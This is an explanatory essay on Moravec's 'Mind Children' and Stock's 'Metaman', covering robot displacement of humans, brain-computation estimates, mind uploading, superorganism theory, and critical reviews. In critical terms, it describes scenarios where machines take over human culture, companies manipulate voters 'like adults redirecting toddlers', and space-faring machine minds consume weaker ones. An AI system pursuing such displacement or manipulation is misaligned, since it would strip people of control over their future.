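# Gregory Stock's "Metaman" and Hans Moravec's "Mind Children": will humans stay part of a machine civilization?

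## Why did Moravec expect robots to replace humanity?

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, ran the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University from 1980. In *Mind Children* (1988), he forecast that intelligent robots would match us within about forty years and then carry on human culture without us. Gregory Stock is a biophysicist who, according to Scripps College, later directed a program on science, technology and society at UCLA. In *Metaman* (1993), he argued that people and machines were already joining into a superorganism, a group of organisms so interdependent that it can count as one living being, as an ant colony does. He called it Metaman and compared people to the cells in its body. The two books differ on whether humans will stay part of a machine civilization or only start one, but Moravec accepted most of Stock's book in his review, *Mankind Unified, Transcended*.

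### Culture as a second inheritance

Moravec's argument begins with heredity. Every organism inherits instructions in DNA. Humans also inherit language and skills, which they pass on by example, speech and, more recently, books and machines. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) called these our two forms of heredity and judged that the cultural one was already by far the larger part of us, measured by information content.

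Cultural evolution is also much faster than genetic evolution, which needs a new body for every experiment. Learning only requires changing the connections between nerve cells, and language lets one animal's discovery reach the others without anyone repeating it. In *After Life*, an article he adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) added that modern technical society was rediscovering in years techniques that biological evolution had taken millions of years to find.

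Culture still needs human bodies to carry it, but people have long been moving parts of it outside themselves. Moravec thought our minds had evolved to hold the skills and memories of a stone-age life, and that we had kept up with ten thousand years of growing complexity through division of labor, schooling, written records, and recently machines that do some of our thinking entirely without us. Each year the machines do more to maintain culture and add to it. Eventually, Moravec wrote in *Mind Children*, they will manage "their own maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement without help". That will complete what he called a genetic takeover, in which one carrier of inherited information replaces another. Here, culture that machines hold and pass on replaces DNA. He thought the takeover had already begun, and he subtitled a chapter he published the following year, *Human Culture* (1989),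 "A Genetic Takeover Underway".

Moravec's scenario requires machines to take over all the work people do, but it doesn't require the robots to be hostile or anyone to decide to hand over to them. The mach
share of the work could grow every year and still level off at ninety percent, with people doing the rest indefinitely, and then culture would never become independent of biology. So Moravec needed a reason to think machines would be able to do everything people do, and he looked for one in the computing power of the brain.

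### The estimate of human equivalence

Moravec used the term "human equivalence" for the point at which a machine matches human abilities, including perceiving the world and moving about in it. To quantify this, he started with the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because it was the best understood major part of the human nervous system. About 100 million photocells detect light. Layers of other cells average and compare their signals to pick out spots, lines and motion, and a million ganglion cells each send the results down the optic nerve about ten times a second.

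Researchers in computer vision had spent twenty years writing programs that find the same features in television images. Each result that such a program produced, the equivalent of one signal from one ganglion cell, cost at least 100 computer instructions. The sum is then short:

1,000,000 cells × 10 results per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second

Moravec estimated that matching the retina would take about a billion instructions per second, roughly the power of a Cray 2, the fastest commercial supercomputer of the day. His extrapolation from the retina to the whole brain is rougher. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume, since retinal neurons are unusually small. Moravec chose a "compromise factor" of 10,000, which is the geometric mean of the two, and arrived at 10 trillion instructions per second for the whole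 brain. A typical desktop computer was about a million times slower.

He then plotted how much calculating power a dollar had bought since the beginning of the century, and found that the cost of calculation had dropped a thousandfold every twenty years. Four such drops make up the trillionfold gain since about 1900 that the book relies on. Two more would supply the missing factor of a million in forty years, which, counting from 1988, is 2028.

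The 2028 date is for the hardware, when a personal computer would have as much computing power as a human brain. In his papers of the early 1990s, Moravec predicted that robots would reach human-level reasoning between 2030 and 2040.

The predicted date depends surprisingly little on the compromise factor, even though the factor looks like the weak point of the estimate. Scaling by neuron count alone would give 1 trillion instructions per second, and scaling by volume alone would give 100 trillion. With costs falling a thousandfold every twenty years, a tenfold error moves the date by less than seven years. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that for his next book, *Robot*, he had switched to volume and raised the requirement to 100 trillion. The date for a personal computer stayed at about 2030 because costs had begun to fall faster. He also recalled having used neuron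 count in the 1980s, which does not fit the compromise factor in the 1989 article. His 1998 chart, *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, shows a thousandfold gain from 1900 to 1940, a millionfold gain from 1940 to 1980, and a still faster pace afterwards.

Moravec's forecast depends far more on the assumption that enough computing power will produce a mind. He could estimate how much computation the retina does because programmers already knew how to do the same work. Nobody had a program for most of what the rest of the brain does, so his extrapolation assumes that such programs are possible (the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose denied this), that they would be about as efficient as the vision programs, and that someone would have written them by the time the hardware was cheap. His earlier forecasts were a reason for caution. In 1974 he had put the requirement at 1 trillion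 operations per second and thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo program could reach it in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he was saying twenty years, given the sort of effort that went into the weapons laboratories.

### Why build intelligence from the bottom up?

Moravec had learned from robots that the software was the harder half of the problem. By the mid-1960s computers could prove theorems in geometry and solve calculus problems about as well as a college freshman. Then research groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and mechanical arms to their machines. Even the best of these robots did worse than a six-month-old child would, taking hours to find a few toy-sized blocks and lift them off a tabletop, and often failing outright. This gap between reasoning and handling objects remained in 1991. By then Carnegie Mellon had produced two desk-sized computers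 that ranked among the world's top 100 chess players, but someone had to type in the moves, and a robot that could find and move the pieces would have been complex and unreliable.

Moravec roughly estimated that an average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about level in narrow areas like chess, and a million times worse at perception, movement and common sense. Other writers now call this contrast Moravec's paradox. He explained it by evolution. Our ancestors' survival had depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain had become very efficient at both. We fail to notice this skill because every human being and most animals share it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and we are bad at it in absolute terms, but we had nothing better to compare ourselves with until computers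 came along.

Moravec bet on robotics, adding abilities to machines a few at a time in roughly the order in which animals had acquired them. The first animals had managed with very small nervous systems, so he expected the small computers of the 1980s to manage the first steps. He thought the existing approach of imitating nerve circuits directly was very slow, partly because examining a working brain is so tedious. Conventional artificial intelligence imitated conscious reasoning, which he reckoned was about one millionth of the problem. A medical program of the time, for example, might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. A machine that moves about must also keep learning about a changing world, and he considered mobility the critical factor.

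In *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, Moravec (1995) described the resulting sequence of "universal" robots, which run different programs for different jobs. One MIPS is a million instructions per second.

| Generation | Years | Computing power | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 MIPS | Reptile | General perception, handling and movement |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 MIPS | Mammal | Learning from success and failure |
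| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 MIPS | Primate | Simulating the world before acting |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 30,000,000 MIPS | Human | Reasoning |

A first-generation robot that bangs its elbow while chopping beef in a cramped kitchen will keep banging it until its owner finds it another place to work or the manufacturer supplies a fix. In a second-generation robot, every step of the program has alternatives, such as chopping with the other hand, each with a numerical weight. A collision lowers the weights of the most recent choices and a job well done raises them, so after enough collisions the robot switches hands. A third-generation robot makes its mistakes beforehand in a simulated kitchen. Moravec expected engineers to create the fourth generation by connecting a reasoning program to the simulator. If such a robot is told that the bath is running, it can work out that the tub will overflow,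 and go and turn off the tap.

Moravec assumed that the conventional AI industry would perfect the reasoning program in parallel and have it ready by about 2030, when the robots would need it.

### Retirement, mind transfer and displacement

Moravec thought fourth-generation robots could replace people in every essential task, including running companies and doing research. He expected the first problem to be economic. People who lose their jobs in farming and manufacturing can sell services to one another for a while, but they must buy food and goods from the automated industries, and robots don't buy services from them in return. Money would collect with the owners of those industries and stop flowing back to everyone else. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, expected voters to fix this by taxing robot companies to fund pensions, with the retirement age gradually falling toward birth.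 He called the result "paradise with plumbing" and thought our hunter-gatherer past had prepared us well for idleness.

The arrangement lasts only as long as people can control the companies that support them. Moravec proposed to keep the vote for humans, build the whole body of corporate law into the machines' motives, have law-abiding companies suppress outlaws, and break up any that grew too large. But he also conceded that companies competing for customers would build ever more accurate models of human psychology and steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers". This seriously weakens his proposal, because retired humanity's main protection is its vote, and the companies would be steering the voters who were supposed to tax them.

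Some people would not want to retire, and for them Moravec described mind transfer, now usually called uploading. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a fully conscious patient and scans the top layer of the brain. It writes a program that models that layer and tunes the program until its signals match those of the living tissue almost perfectly. The patient can press a button to switch from the tissue to the simulation, and should notice no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the change permanent, removes the redundant cells and moves to the next layer. At the end the skull is empty, the old body dies, and the simulation wakes in a new one.

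Moravec's argument depends on the transfer being gradual. The patient never loses the train of thought, so there seems to be no moment at which one person stops and another begins. This persuades only someone who already accepts that a person is a pattern of activity that a program can continue. The idea still has followers. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, relays a researcher's account of a Silicon Valley dinner at which the host told guests from the AI industry that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically.

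Moravec thought that even people who successfully transferred their minds to machines would not stay human for long. A transferred mind could run a thousand times faster, copy itself, and trade memories and skills with other minds. Because other minds would often have better skills to offer, he expected that each mind would eventually remember mostly other people's experiences, and that life, death and identity would lose their present meaning. In the 1993 version, he added that anyone who wanted to go beyond broad human bounds would have to give up human legal status, take a severance payment and leave Earth. In space, these "Exes", which would include former humans and former companies, would redesign themselves at will and compete for matter and energy. Their neighbors would probably use those that fell behind as raw material. He thought this might also happen routinely to humans who waited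 too long to leave Earth.

Moravec saw intelligent machines as "the children of our minds" because they learn our skills, share our goals and take shape from our values, so he did not regard being replaced by them as a defeat. The "mind children" of his title descend from our culture rather than our genes. Still, the book describes the human race as "swept away by the tide of cultural change", and this counts as continuation only if culture is the larger part of what we are. Even then, the later papers make the claim harder to defend. In them, the laws that people built into the machines lose their force out in space, and selection decides which principles survive. Moravec hoped that decency would survive, since beings that live forever and remember everything have good reason to protect their reputations. But that decency would come from self-interest and have little to do with the machines'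 descent from us.

### The forecasts in late 2026

The hardware arrived earlier than Moravec expected. He noted that by 2004 Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured more than 10 trillion operations per second. Graphics cards for home computers passed that speed in the late 2010s, roughly a decade ahead of his schedule. This hardware did not bring a human-equivalent machine, which supports the point that the date depended on software.

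Some forecasters expect human-level AI in 2027 or 2028, and others expect it around the middle of the century. Moravec's forecast of forty years is therefore now at the early end of the range that serious people defend, which few would have said in the 1990s.

Moravec's first generation of robots, which he expected between 2000 and 2010, is late. He thought they would start in factories and then become cheap enough for some households. Ghoshal (2026), in *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700*, reported that companies had only just begun to take pre-orders for machines that do laundry and tidy a living room. That robot costs $1,688, so Moravec was right that a household robot would one day cost less than a small car, but it can't yet do what he expected at that price. Shen and Du (2026), in *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, reported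 that a robot in Wuhan fetched bread, heated some chicken in a microwave and served breakfast in just under eight minutes. It did this in a model apartment, though the developer has put a first batch of 100 into household testing. A San Francisco company is betting that humanoids can clean real, cluttered homes, where earlier automation had struggled (Frandino, 2026, *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*). Experts told CBS News that wider adoption would take years (*Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, 2026).

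Sales are growing nonetheless. Manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Counterpoint Research count cited in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, but most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and other public venues. Household robots are attempting chores Moravec assigned to the first generation, at a time when he expected the third to be about half over, though they learn in ways he reserved for later models.

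Machine reasoning has advanced much further. AI systems now prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, so Moravec was right that reasoning was the easier half of the problem, and nearly right that superb reasoning would be available by about 2030. But he was wrong about where it would come from. The systems that reason best are neural networks that learned largely from enormous quantities of text, without first having to acquire the abilities of a reptile and then a monkey. He had thought neural networks were suited to simple learning tasks, like the conditioning of a slug.

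This matters for the takeover because maintenance and reproduction are largely physical work. A program that can solve an open problem in mathematics still needs people to build its data center, make its chips and replace its failed parts. How long this dependence lasts may depend on the reasoning systems, which can help design robots and write their control software. Moravec expected something similar from his fourth generation of robots, which would design their own successors.

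## What did Stock mean by a planetary superorganism, and what place did he give humans?

Stock counted people, along with their machines, crops and domestic animals, as parts of the planetary superorganism he called Metaman. In his view, the future of humans therefore depends on what happens to the cells of such an organism. Moravec, by contrast, expected machines to inherit human culture and carry on without us.

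### From the ant colony to the planet

The entomologist William Morton Wheeler argued in a 1910 lecture that an ant colony is an organism. *The Ant-Colony as an Organism* defines an organism as a coordinated system of activities that feeds itself, reproduces and protects itself. An ant colony does all three as a unit. It fights off intruders and resists merging with other colonies, and its nest serves it roughly as a shell serves a mollusk. The queen and the young winged males and females handle reproduction, like an animal's egg and sperm cells, while the workers and soldiers are normally sterile and correspond to the rest of the body. Workers live three or four years at most, but a colony can last thirty or forty. Wheeler believed that human society was a real organism too, which is harder to argue because most people reproduce, unlike most ants in a colony.

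Francis Heylighen (2007), in *The Global Superorganism*, credits Stock with tracing the comparison between societies and organisms back at least as far as Aristotle. The philosopher Herbert Spencer worked it out in detail in *The Principles of Sociology, vol. 1*, first published in 1876. He argued that an animal is a living whole because its parts depend on one another, so that when the lungs stop, the heart soon stops too. In the same way, ironworkers have to stop if the miners send them no ore. Spencer also called every organism of appreciable size a society, a remark Stock repeats in his book.

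Spencer admitted one extreme difference between an animal and a society, which is that an animal's cells touch each other while people are scattered. He wrote that someone who wanted to narrow the gap might point out that nails, hair and horns belong to an animal's body though they are hardly alive, and might then count domestic animals and crops as parts of society. Stock's list of Metaman's parts is very similar but adds machines.

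Principia Cybernetica Web's annotated reading list, *References on the Global Brain / Superorganism*, also includes Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit paleontologist. He popularized the word "noosphere" for the network of thought and communication that surrounds the planet.

The closest rival to Metaman is Gaia, James Lovelock's name for all of life on Earth seen as one self-regulating system. According to the Kirkus review of Stock's book, humanity is only one component of Gaia, which might eliminate us if we did too much damage. The review said that Stock placed humanity at the core of Metaman and put human purposes first. Moravec read the book as an account of Metaman absorbing and displacing Gaia, with wilderness surviving only because people value it.

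But Stock didn't think Metaman was ready to do Gaia's job. He compared managing the climate to having a dial for your own pulse, which would soon become a burden because a pulse that used to regulate itself would need constant attention. He thought people should protect the natural systems they had until they could build a planetary system that was as robust.

### Why Stock thought the whole was alive

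Stock saw the history of life as a series of jumps between levels of organization. Bacteria formed when a membrane enclosed a set of chemical reactions. Different bacteria then joined in symbiosis to make complex cells, and clusters of sister cells became animals. Each new kind of organism was made of living things from the level below. Stock thought that humans, joined with one another and with other species, were now making the next jump, which he called the greatest advance in living systems in some 700 million years.

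This history shows only that another level is possible. To argue that it has arrived, Stock relied on interdependence. An animal's cells do different jobs that together keep it alive, and he argued that human activities had come to work together in the same way. In his summary, Moravec dates the change to the last century, when transport and communication connected specialists across the world. The dependence is certainly real. In a 1996 parody of the superorganism idea, quoted on Principia Cybernetica Web, David Williams imagined Bill Gates as "a bloated corpse in the sun" after four days alone on the veldt.

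Still, people are much less dependent than cells. For most of our history we lived in small bands that could feed themselves. People can also change occupations, as when an accountant retrains as a nurse, while a liver cell remains a liver cell. Heylighen, who is sympathetic to the superorganism idea, thought human society was closer to a sponge or a slime mold, whose cells can survive alone as well as together. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Social Superorganism and its Global Brain* cites the remaining competition and conflict between people as evidence that we are far more independent than ants. In a 1995 paper with Donald Campbell, Heylighen had concluded that humanity could not yet be seen as a superorganism.

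Stock also had to explain how machines could be part of a living thing, and he compared them to shells and teeth. These aren't alive, but they are part of an animal because its cells deposited them and they are integrated into its form. People make machines, and civilization can't function without them, so Stock counted machines as part of Metaman for the same reasons. This is a good answer to the objection that organisms can't contain dead matter. But it assumes that there is already an organism for the machines to belong to, so it can't help to prove that there is one. The comparison also fits the machines of 1993 better than the ones Moravec forecast, which would be able to repair and reproduce themselves, as shells can't.

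Stock concluded from this that Metaman is literally a living being, though *Publishers Weekly*, in its review of his book, took the claim as only a metaphor. Whether Metaman counts as a living being depends largely on how a superorganism is defined. Stock required only that its members be "so fully tied together" that they make up one creature, which leaves open how tight the ties have to be.

Heylighen thought books like Stock's were mostly metaphorical because they pointed out analogies without analyzing the mechanisms behind them. He proposed a stricter test, taken from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who defined a living system as a network of processes that keeps producing its own components. The world as a whole passes because people and machines together produce more people and machines, but a single country fails because it brings in people, goods and knowledge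 from outside. For the world to pass, Heylighen had to drop the requirement that a living system make its own physical boundary, as a cell makes its membrane. Maturana and Varela would have reserved the concept for biological organisms. Metaman is therefore alive under a reasonable definition, but not under the one that fits cells best.

### Metaman's organs and its way of evolving

Stock described Metaman's anatomy at length. His own account, filled out with the summaries by Kirkus and Moravec, gives the following organs.

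| Function | What performs it in Metaman |
|---|---|
| Circulation | Trade and transport by water, road, rail and pipe |
| Senses | Satellites and countless other instruments |
| Nerves | Telecommunications, mail and travelers |
| Memory | Human minds, libraries and electronic data banks |
| Brain | The networks of science, government and business |
| Reproduction | Colonies in space, in the future |

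A nervous system senses, interprets and responds, and Stock argued that Metaman does all three. In the 1980s, for example, instruments on the ground and in orbit recorded a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, scientists traced it to industrial chemicals, and governments agreed to phase them out. No single person did all of this. Stock believed that Metaman really does think in this distributed way, and that it might one day develop a kind of planetary consciousness. Moravec suggested that the mass media might be that consciousness, because they can quickly turn the world's attention to one issue.

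Stock's everyday example was the telephone. He wrote that even a simple one reflects global networks of manufacturing, transport and communication, along with the knowledge people have accumulated over history. Nobody could make an ordinary desk phone of 1993 alone. Its wires began as copper ore and its plastic case as oil. The ships and trucks that carried these materials to factories were part of the superorganism's circulation. The engineers who designed the phone relied on its memory, in this case more than a century of recorded work on electricity and sound. Once plugged in, the phone became a tiny part of the superorganism's nervous system, but it couldn't work without an exchange at the other end of the line and a power station to run the exchange.

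The phone shows how much people depend on strangers. It is weaker evidence for a living being, because economists have long described this dependence without assuming one. Adam Smith made much the same observation about a laborer's woolen coat in 1776 and used it to explain the division of labor.

Stock also had to explain how Metaman could evolve. Animals evolved because some left more offspring than others, but there is only one Metaman, with no rivals or offspring. Stock's answer was that it evolves by rearranging itself, as people build cities, found industries, move between continents and redraw borders within the same organism. People also design things consciously and test them as models first, which takes a small fraction of the time and energy needed to build the real thing, whereas biological evolution has to try out every variation in a living body. Stock concluded that Metaman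 had internalized natural selection and so moved beyond it. In Moravec's summary, people come up with new devices by design, simulation or chance, the market sorts them, and the successful ones spread through the whole organism, perhaps a million times as fast as in Darwinian evolution.

This describes technological change well, but it makes Metaman less like an animal. If companies and products compete inside Metaman, selection still operates among its parts. A healthy body suppresses competition among its cells, and cancer results when a line of cells escapes that control and multiplies at the expense of the rest. Cells can cooperate so fully because they carry the same genes, and Heylighen likewise explained insect societies by close kinship. Humans are not close kin to most of the people they depend on.

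### The place of people

Stock was optimistic about life inside Metaman. "Humans and machines are not competing," he wrote, "they are collaborating." He thought Metaman lets people express their individuality more fully, because it shelters and feeds them and extends their powers. An average person in a developed country can visit distant lands, hear the world's best musicians, talk to someone thousands of miles away and eat fresh fruit in winter, all of which royalty would once have envied. His evidence comes from rich countries, but he expected Metaman to spread to the others.

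He was much less reassuring about control. In his account, Metaman's behavior is the sum of everything individuals do, yet any one individual has little control over its long-term direction. The Kirkus review of Stock's book noted his claim that individual privacy must give way to Metaman's need to collect data. Someone can have more choices than a medieval king and still have no say in where Metaman is going. Comparing people to cells hides this problem, because we don't think of cells as having preferences.

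Stock also expected humans, the cells of the superorganism, to change. Electronic connections to the nervous system would let people operate devices by thought, which he compared to telekinesis, and implanted telephones would come close to telepathy. He considered even taking medicine an indirect union with machines, because it makes the pharmaceutical industry a sort of external prosthesis that everyone shares. Once people could redesign their own bodies, he expected human forms to become as varied as clothes and cars.

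He accepted that humankind as we know it might disappear as a result, but he used the idea of pseudoextinction to explain why this need not be a tragedy. A species undergoes pseudoextinction when it gives rise to new forms that then replace it. The passenger pigeon died out and left no descendants. *Homo erectus* is also extinct, but Stock said that it lives on in us, its direct descendants. He thought *Homo sapiens* would undergo pseudoextinction too, when its line branches in many directions.

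The example of *Homo erectus* is less comforting than Stock made it sound. The species lived across much of Africa and Asia, and our ancestry probably runs through its African populations. The last known ones, on Java, died out roughly 110,000 years ago and left few descendants, if any. Most of the species therefore died out as the passenger pigeon did, rather than evolving into us. If humans branch into many forms, some branches could die out too, and people who decline to be redesigned would have the most reason to worry. Pseudoextinction also concerns biological descent, so it fits genetically engineered children much better than it fits robots, whose only descent from us is cultural.

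Stock therefore put humans at the center of Metaman and also expected *Homo sapiens* to be transcended. Moravec noticed the tension. Early in the book, humans are likely to remain part of Metaman indefinitely, but later, technologies will probably reshape or replace them completely. The two positions are consistent if "humans" means whoever descends from us, but then Stock was promising a place to our successors, which is much less than he seemed to promise his readers. Comparing people to cells doesn't guarantee us a lasting place either. Spencer observed in *The Principles of Sociology, vol. 1* that a body outlives its cells and a firm outlives its founders, because each can replace its members without stopping work.

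Stock still seems to hold both views. In *A conversation with Gregory Stock (2)*, the writer Giulio Prisco reports that Stock expects technology to transcend us but thinks nothing will ever replace the experiential side of life.

### Stock's forecasts since 1993

According to the publisher's description of Stock's book, war between major powers is unlikely ever to occur again. The United States, Russia and China have not gone to war with one another so far, but thirty-three years is a short time to test that forecast. The great powers of Europe went forty-three years without fighting each other before 1914, and they traded heavily too. If Stock's reason was that economies had become too interdependent for war, then Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is evidence against the reason, though not against the forecast. Russia invaded even though it was selling much of its gas to the countries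 most likely to impose sanctions. Nuclear weapons probably explain more of the peace among the major powers than trade does.

According to the same description, Stock denied that environmental problems were carrying humanity toward destruction. The *Publishers Weekly* review of the book added that he saw Metaman responding, though slowly, to global warming, overpopulation and the need to replace fossil fuels. He was right that it would be slow. Population growth has fallen considerably, and solar power is now among the cheapest sources of electricity. But fossil fuels still supply about four fifths of the world's energy, and burning them releases over 50% more carbon dioxide each year than in 1993. The instruments have worked very well, but the response has been poor, unlike a nervous system's quick reaction to a burn.

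Human bodies have changed much less than Stock expected. A small number of paralyzed people can now move a cursor by thought, with electrodes in the brain. After *Metaman*, according to Scripps College, Stock helped organize the first conference on human germline engineering, which makes genetic changes that children inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, and a court later sent him to prison. There is still only one human form. People got most of the benefits of an implanted telephone from a phone in their pocket, which requires no surgery and is easy to replace. Stock may have underestimated how closely people could join with machines while keeping them outside the body.

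Stock's prediction about collective memory has held up better. He expected Metaman to truly have a mind of its own once its store of information was largely electronic and as easy to manipulate as the patterns in a brain. Most of what people write and record is now digital, and neural networks trained on it can reason about it. It is hard to judge whether this gives Metaman a mind of its own, because Stock didn't say what would count as evidence. For now there are many such systems, owned by rival companies, and no single system directs Metaman as a whole.

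## How did reviewers receive the two books?

Harvard University Press asked John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", whether it should publish *Mind Children*. In his *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), he recommended publishing it. McCarthy knew Moravec, who had written his doctoral thesis at McCarthy's laboratory. McCarthy found some of the ideas convincing but not others, and thought the book would stretch people's imaginations. He liked a passage on skyhooks, long cables for lifting cargo into orbit, but couldn't see its connection to the rest of the book. He also wanted fuller references and a franker admission that some of the book was wishful thinking.

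*Mind Children* came out in October 1988. By the second week of January, *The Washington Post*, *The New York Times* and *The New Yorker* had all reviewed it, as Moravec's index *Book Reviews of Mind Children* shows.

### Where does the science end?

McCarthy's remark about wishful thinking concerned nanocomputers, machines built at the scale of molecules. Roger Penrose made a similar complaint about much of "Mind Children" in The New York Review of Books in February 1990. He thought Moravec was at his best when describing what robots could already do, but he objected mainly that readers couldn't tell established fact from "wild speculation". His examples included computers made from the matter of neutron stars, with 10^30 times the power of a human mind, and the inhabitants of a computer game who become self-aware and escape into our world. He would not have objected to these ideas as science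 fiction.

Penrose was most severe about Moravec's proposal for raising the dead. Computers can work out where the planets were centuries ago, and Moravec proposed that much better ones could run the laws of physics backward from the present and recover everyone who had ever lived. Penrose called this "a total misconception", because no increase in computing power would make it possible and nobody could measure the present state of the world accurately enough. Moravec kept the idea. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile for *Wired*, Platt reports him saying that future machines could re-create our whole civilization this way, and that we are therefore probably living in a re-creation already.

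Moravec may have seen the complaint coming. His *Publications* lists three pieces, jointly titled "Harvard Doesn't Publish Science Fiction", in a collection that the science-fiction publisher Baen Books released eight months before *Mind Children* appeared. One of the pieces was about superdense computers, which are also in *Mind Children*, a Harvard book.

The complaint is fair, but the central forecast depends on enough computing power and the right programs, not on neutron stars or resurrection. McCarthy had questioned the connection between power and programs long before. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), he saw no guarantee that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He also thought that the computers of 1976 could reach it if someone programmed them well enough. The first opinion has held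 up better than the second. Hardware alone did not produce a human-equivalent machine, but the neural networks that now reason best need vastly more computing power than any machine had in 1976.

The economist Robin Hanson was more open to Moravec's case for computing power. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), he wrote that a later article by Moravec had made him seriously consider becoming much more hopeful about AI. But he too criticized Moravec's presentation, mainly because Moravec hadn't tried to anticipate objections.

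Noel Perrin, who reviewed *Mind Children* for the *Washington Post*, was half-persuaded by it. In *Anything We Can Do They Can Do Better* (Perrin, 1988), he guessed that it was the most lurid book Harvard had ever published, and conceded that it would be easy to dismiss Moravec as a mad scientist. But he had read it alongside *Inside the Robot Kingdom*, a sober business book by the journalist Frederik Schodt, which described a factory at the Japanese firm Fanuc that ran unattended at night and a construction robot that, according to its makers, did the work of three plasterers. Perrin took these examples as support for Moravec's claim that robots were gaining fast on every human ability.

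These machines support Moravec's forecast less than Perrin thought, because each did one kind of job in a setting that people had arranged for it, while Moravec was forecasting machines that could do any job. Perrin admitted that robot plasterers were a long way from robots that rule the universe. He added that it might be a little harder to be skeptical after the next millionfold increase in computing power, which home computers have since achieved.

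In the frontwheeldrive interview *Robots Rising*, Moravec answered doubters with "Just wait and see!" He predicted that soon after 2018 they would be able to argue their case with "wily conversational programs". They can now do so, and his date was very nearly right.

### Can a computer have a mind?

Several reviewers were less worried about the schedule than about what Moravec had taken for granted. The poet and novelist Brad Leithauser, reviewing the book for *The New Yorker* in *No Loyalty to DNA* (1989), objected to how Moravec wrote about pain. Moravec had described software that sends a robot two kinds of message. A "pleasure" message makes it more likely to continue what it is doing, and a "pain" message tends to interrupt it. Moravec later drops the quotation marks and writes of a robot's pain as though it were the same thing as ours. Leithauser thought that most experts would probably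 side with Moravec, but that Moravec was unwise not to argue the point.

Penrose argued against Moravec's assumption, which he called strong AI. This is the view that all thought and consciousness is computation, whether a brain, an electronic computer or a system of cogs and wheels carries it out. He contrasted this view with two alternatives. The philosopher John Searle held that a computer could in principle simulate everything the brain does, but that the simulation would not make it conscious. Penrose himself believed that conscious thought depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate. Some mathematical problems have definite answers but cannot be solved in general by any program, such as whether a given program will ever stop running, and Penrose suspected that the laws of physics behind consciousness were of this kind.

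| View | Could a computer match human intelligence? | Would it be conscious? | What Penrose expected to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AI | Yes | Yes | A takeover like Moravec's, though perhaps not within forty years |
| Searle's | Yes | No | Rule by robots that feel nothing |
| Penrose's own | No | No | Computers stay subservient and people guide society |

Moravec's forecast that robots will displace humans doesn't depend on strong AI, because the robots would take over on Searle's view too. But his reason for welcoming displacement, that the robots would be our children, does depend on it. If Searle was right, they would carry on human culture with nobody there to experience it. Penrose called that prospect dismal and complained that Moravec hadn't even discussed it.

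Moravec later responded to Searle's best-known argument, the Chinese Room, which imagines someone who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rulebook. Searle concludes that following a program isn't enough for understanding, because this person understands none of the conversation. Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999*, replied that someone working by hand would need perhaps 50,000 years and billions of notes to produce each second of intelligent conversation. That is a good reason to distrust our intuitions about the room, since we picture a man with a book, but it doesn't show that the whole process, run at full speed, would understand anything.

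Searle also left open the possibility of a conscious robot. In a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books, he said he did not think that being made of transistors prevents a computer from being conscious. He thought that particular brain processes cause consciousness, and that anything else that causes it must have the relevant causal powers. A robot might have those powers, but its makers couldn't establish this by pointing to its program.

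Moravec also had a more practical answer. Platt reports his argument that a robot that understands people could act as if it were conscious and claim to be, and nobody could prove otherwise. This has become less persuasive now that such machines exist. A program that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including people's descriptions of their feelings, can describe feelings fluently whether or not it has any.

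Moravec replied differently to Penrose's own view. He wrote Penrose an open letter in the month of the review, and a librarians' association later printed a *Letter from Moravec to Penrose* (1992). By 1995 Moravec had a longer argument to answer, because Penrose had built much of *Shadows of the Mind*, his second book on the subject, around the logician Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel had proved that any consistent system of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

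Penrose imagined a society of robots that check mathematical proofs with an algorithm that never makes a mistake. One can construct from this algorithm a statement that amounts to "this algorithm cannot certify this statement". If the algorithm certified it, the statement would be false and the algorithm would have made a mistake. So the algorithm can't certify it, which means the statement is true. A human can follow this reasoning and recognize a truth that the algorithm can't certify. Penrose concluded that human understanding isn't an algorithm.

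Penrose had written part of the argument as a dialogue in which the robot breaks down and its maker switches it off. Moravec (1995) continued the dialogue in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains*. In his version, the robot was only pretending to break down, and its maker turns out to be Penrose in a mask. The robot explains that it can certify the statement too, by running a proof checker separate from the one its society uses. The fictional Penrose objects that there must also be a statement this second checker can't certify. The robot agrees and offers him one that he can't certify himself: "Penrose must err to believe this sentence." Penrose can't believe it without being wrong, so the robot can see that it is true.

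The fictional Penrose dismisses this as the old liar paradox in sloppy English. He has a point, because Gödel's statements are precise claims about numbers. Still, the joke shows that a thinker who can't assert a truth that others can see isn't necessarily inferior to them.

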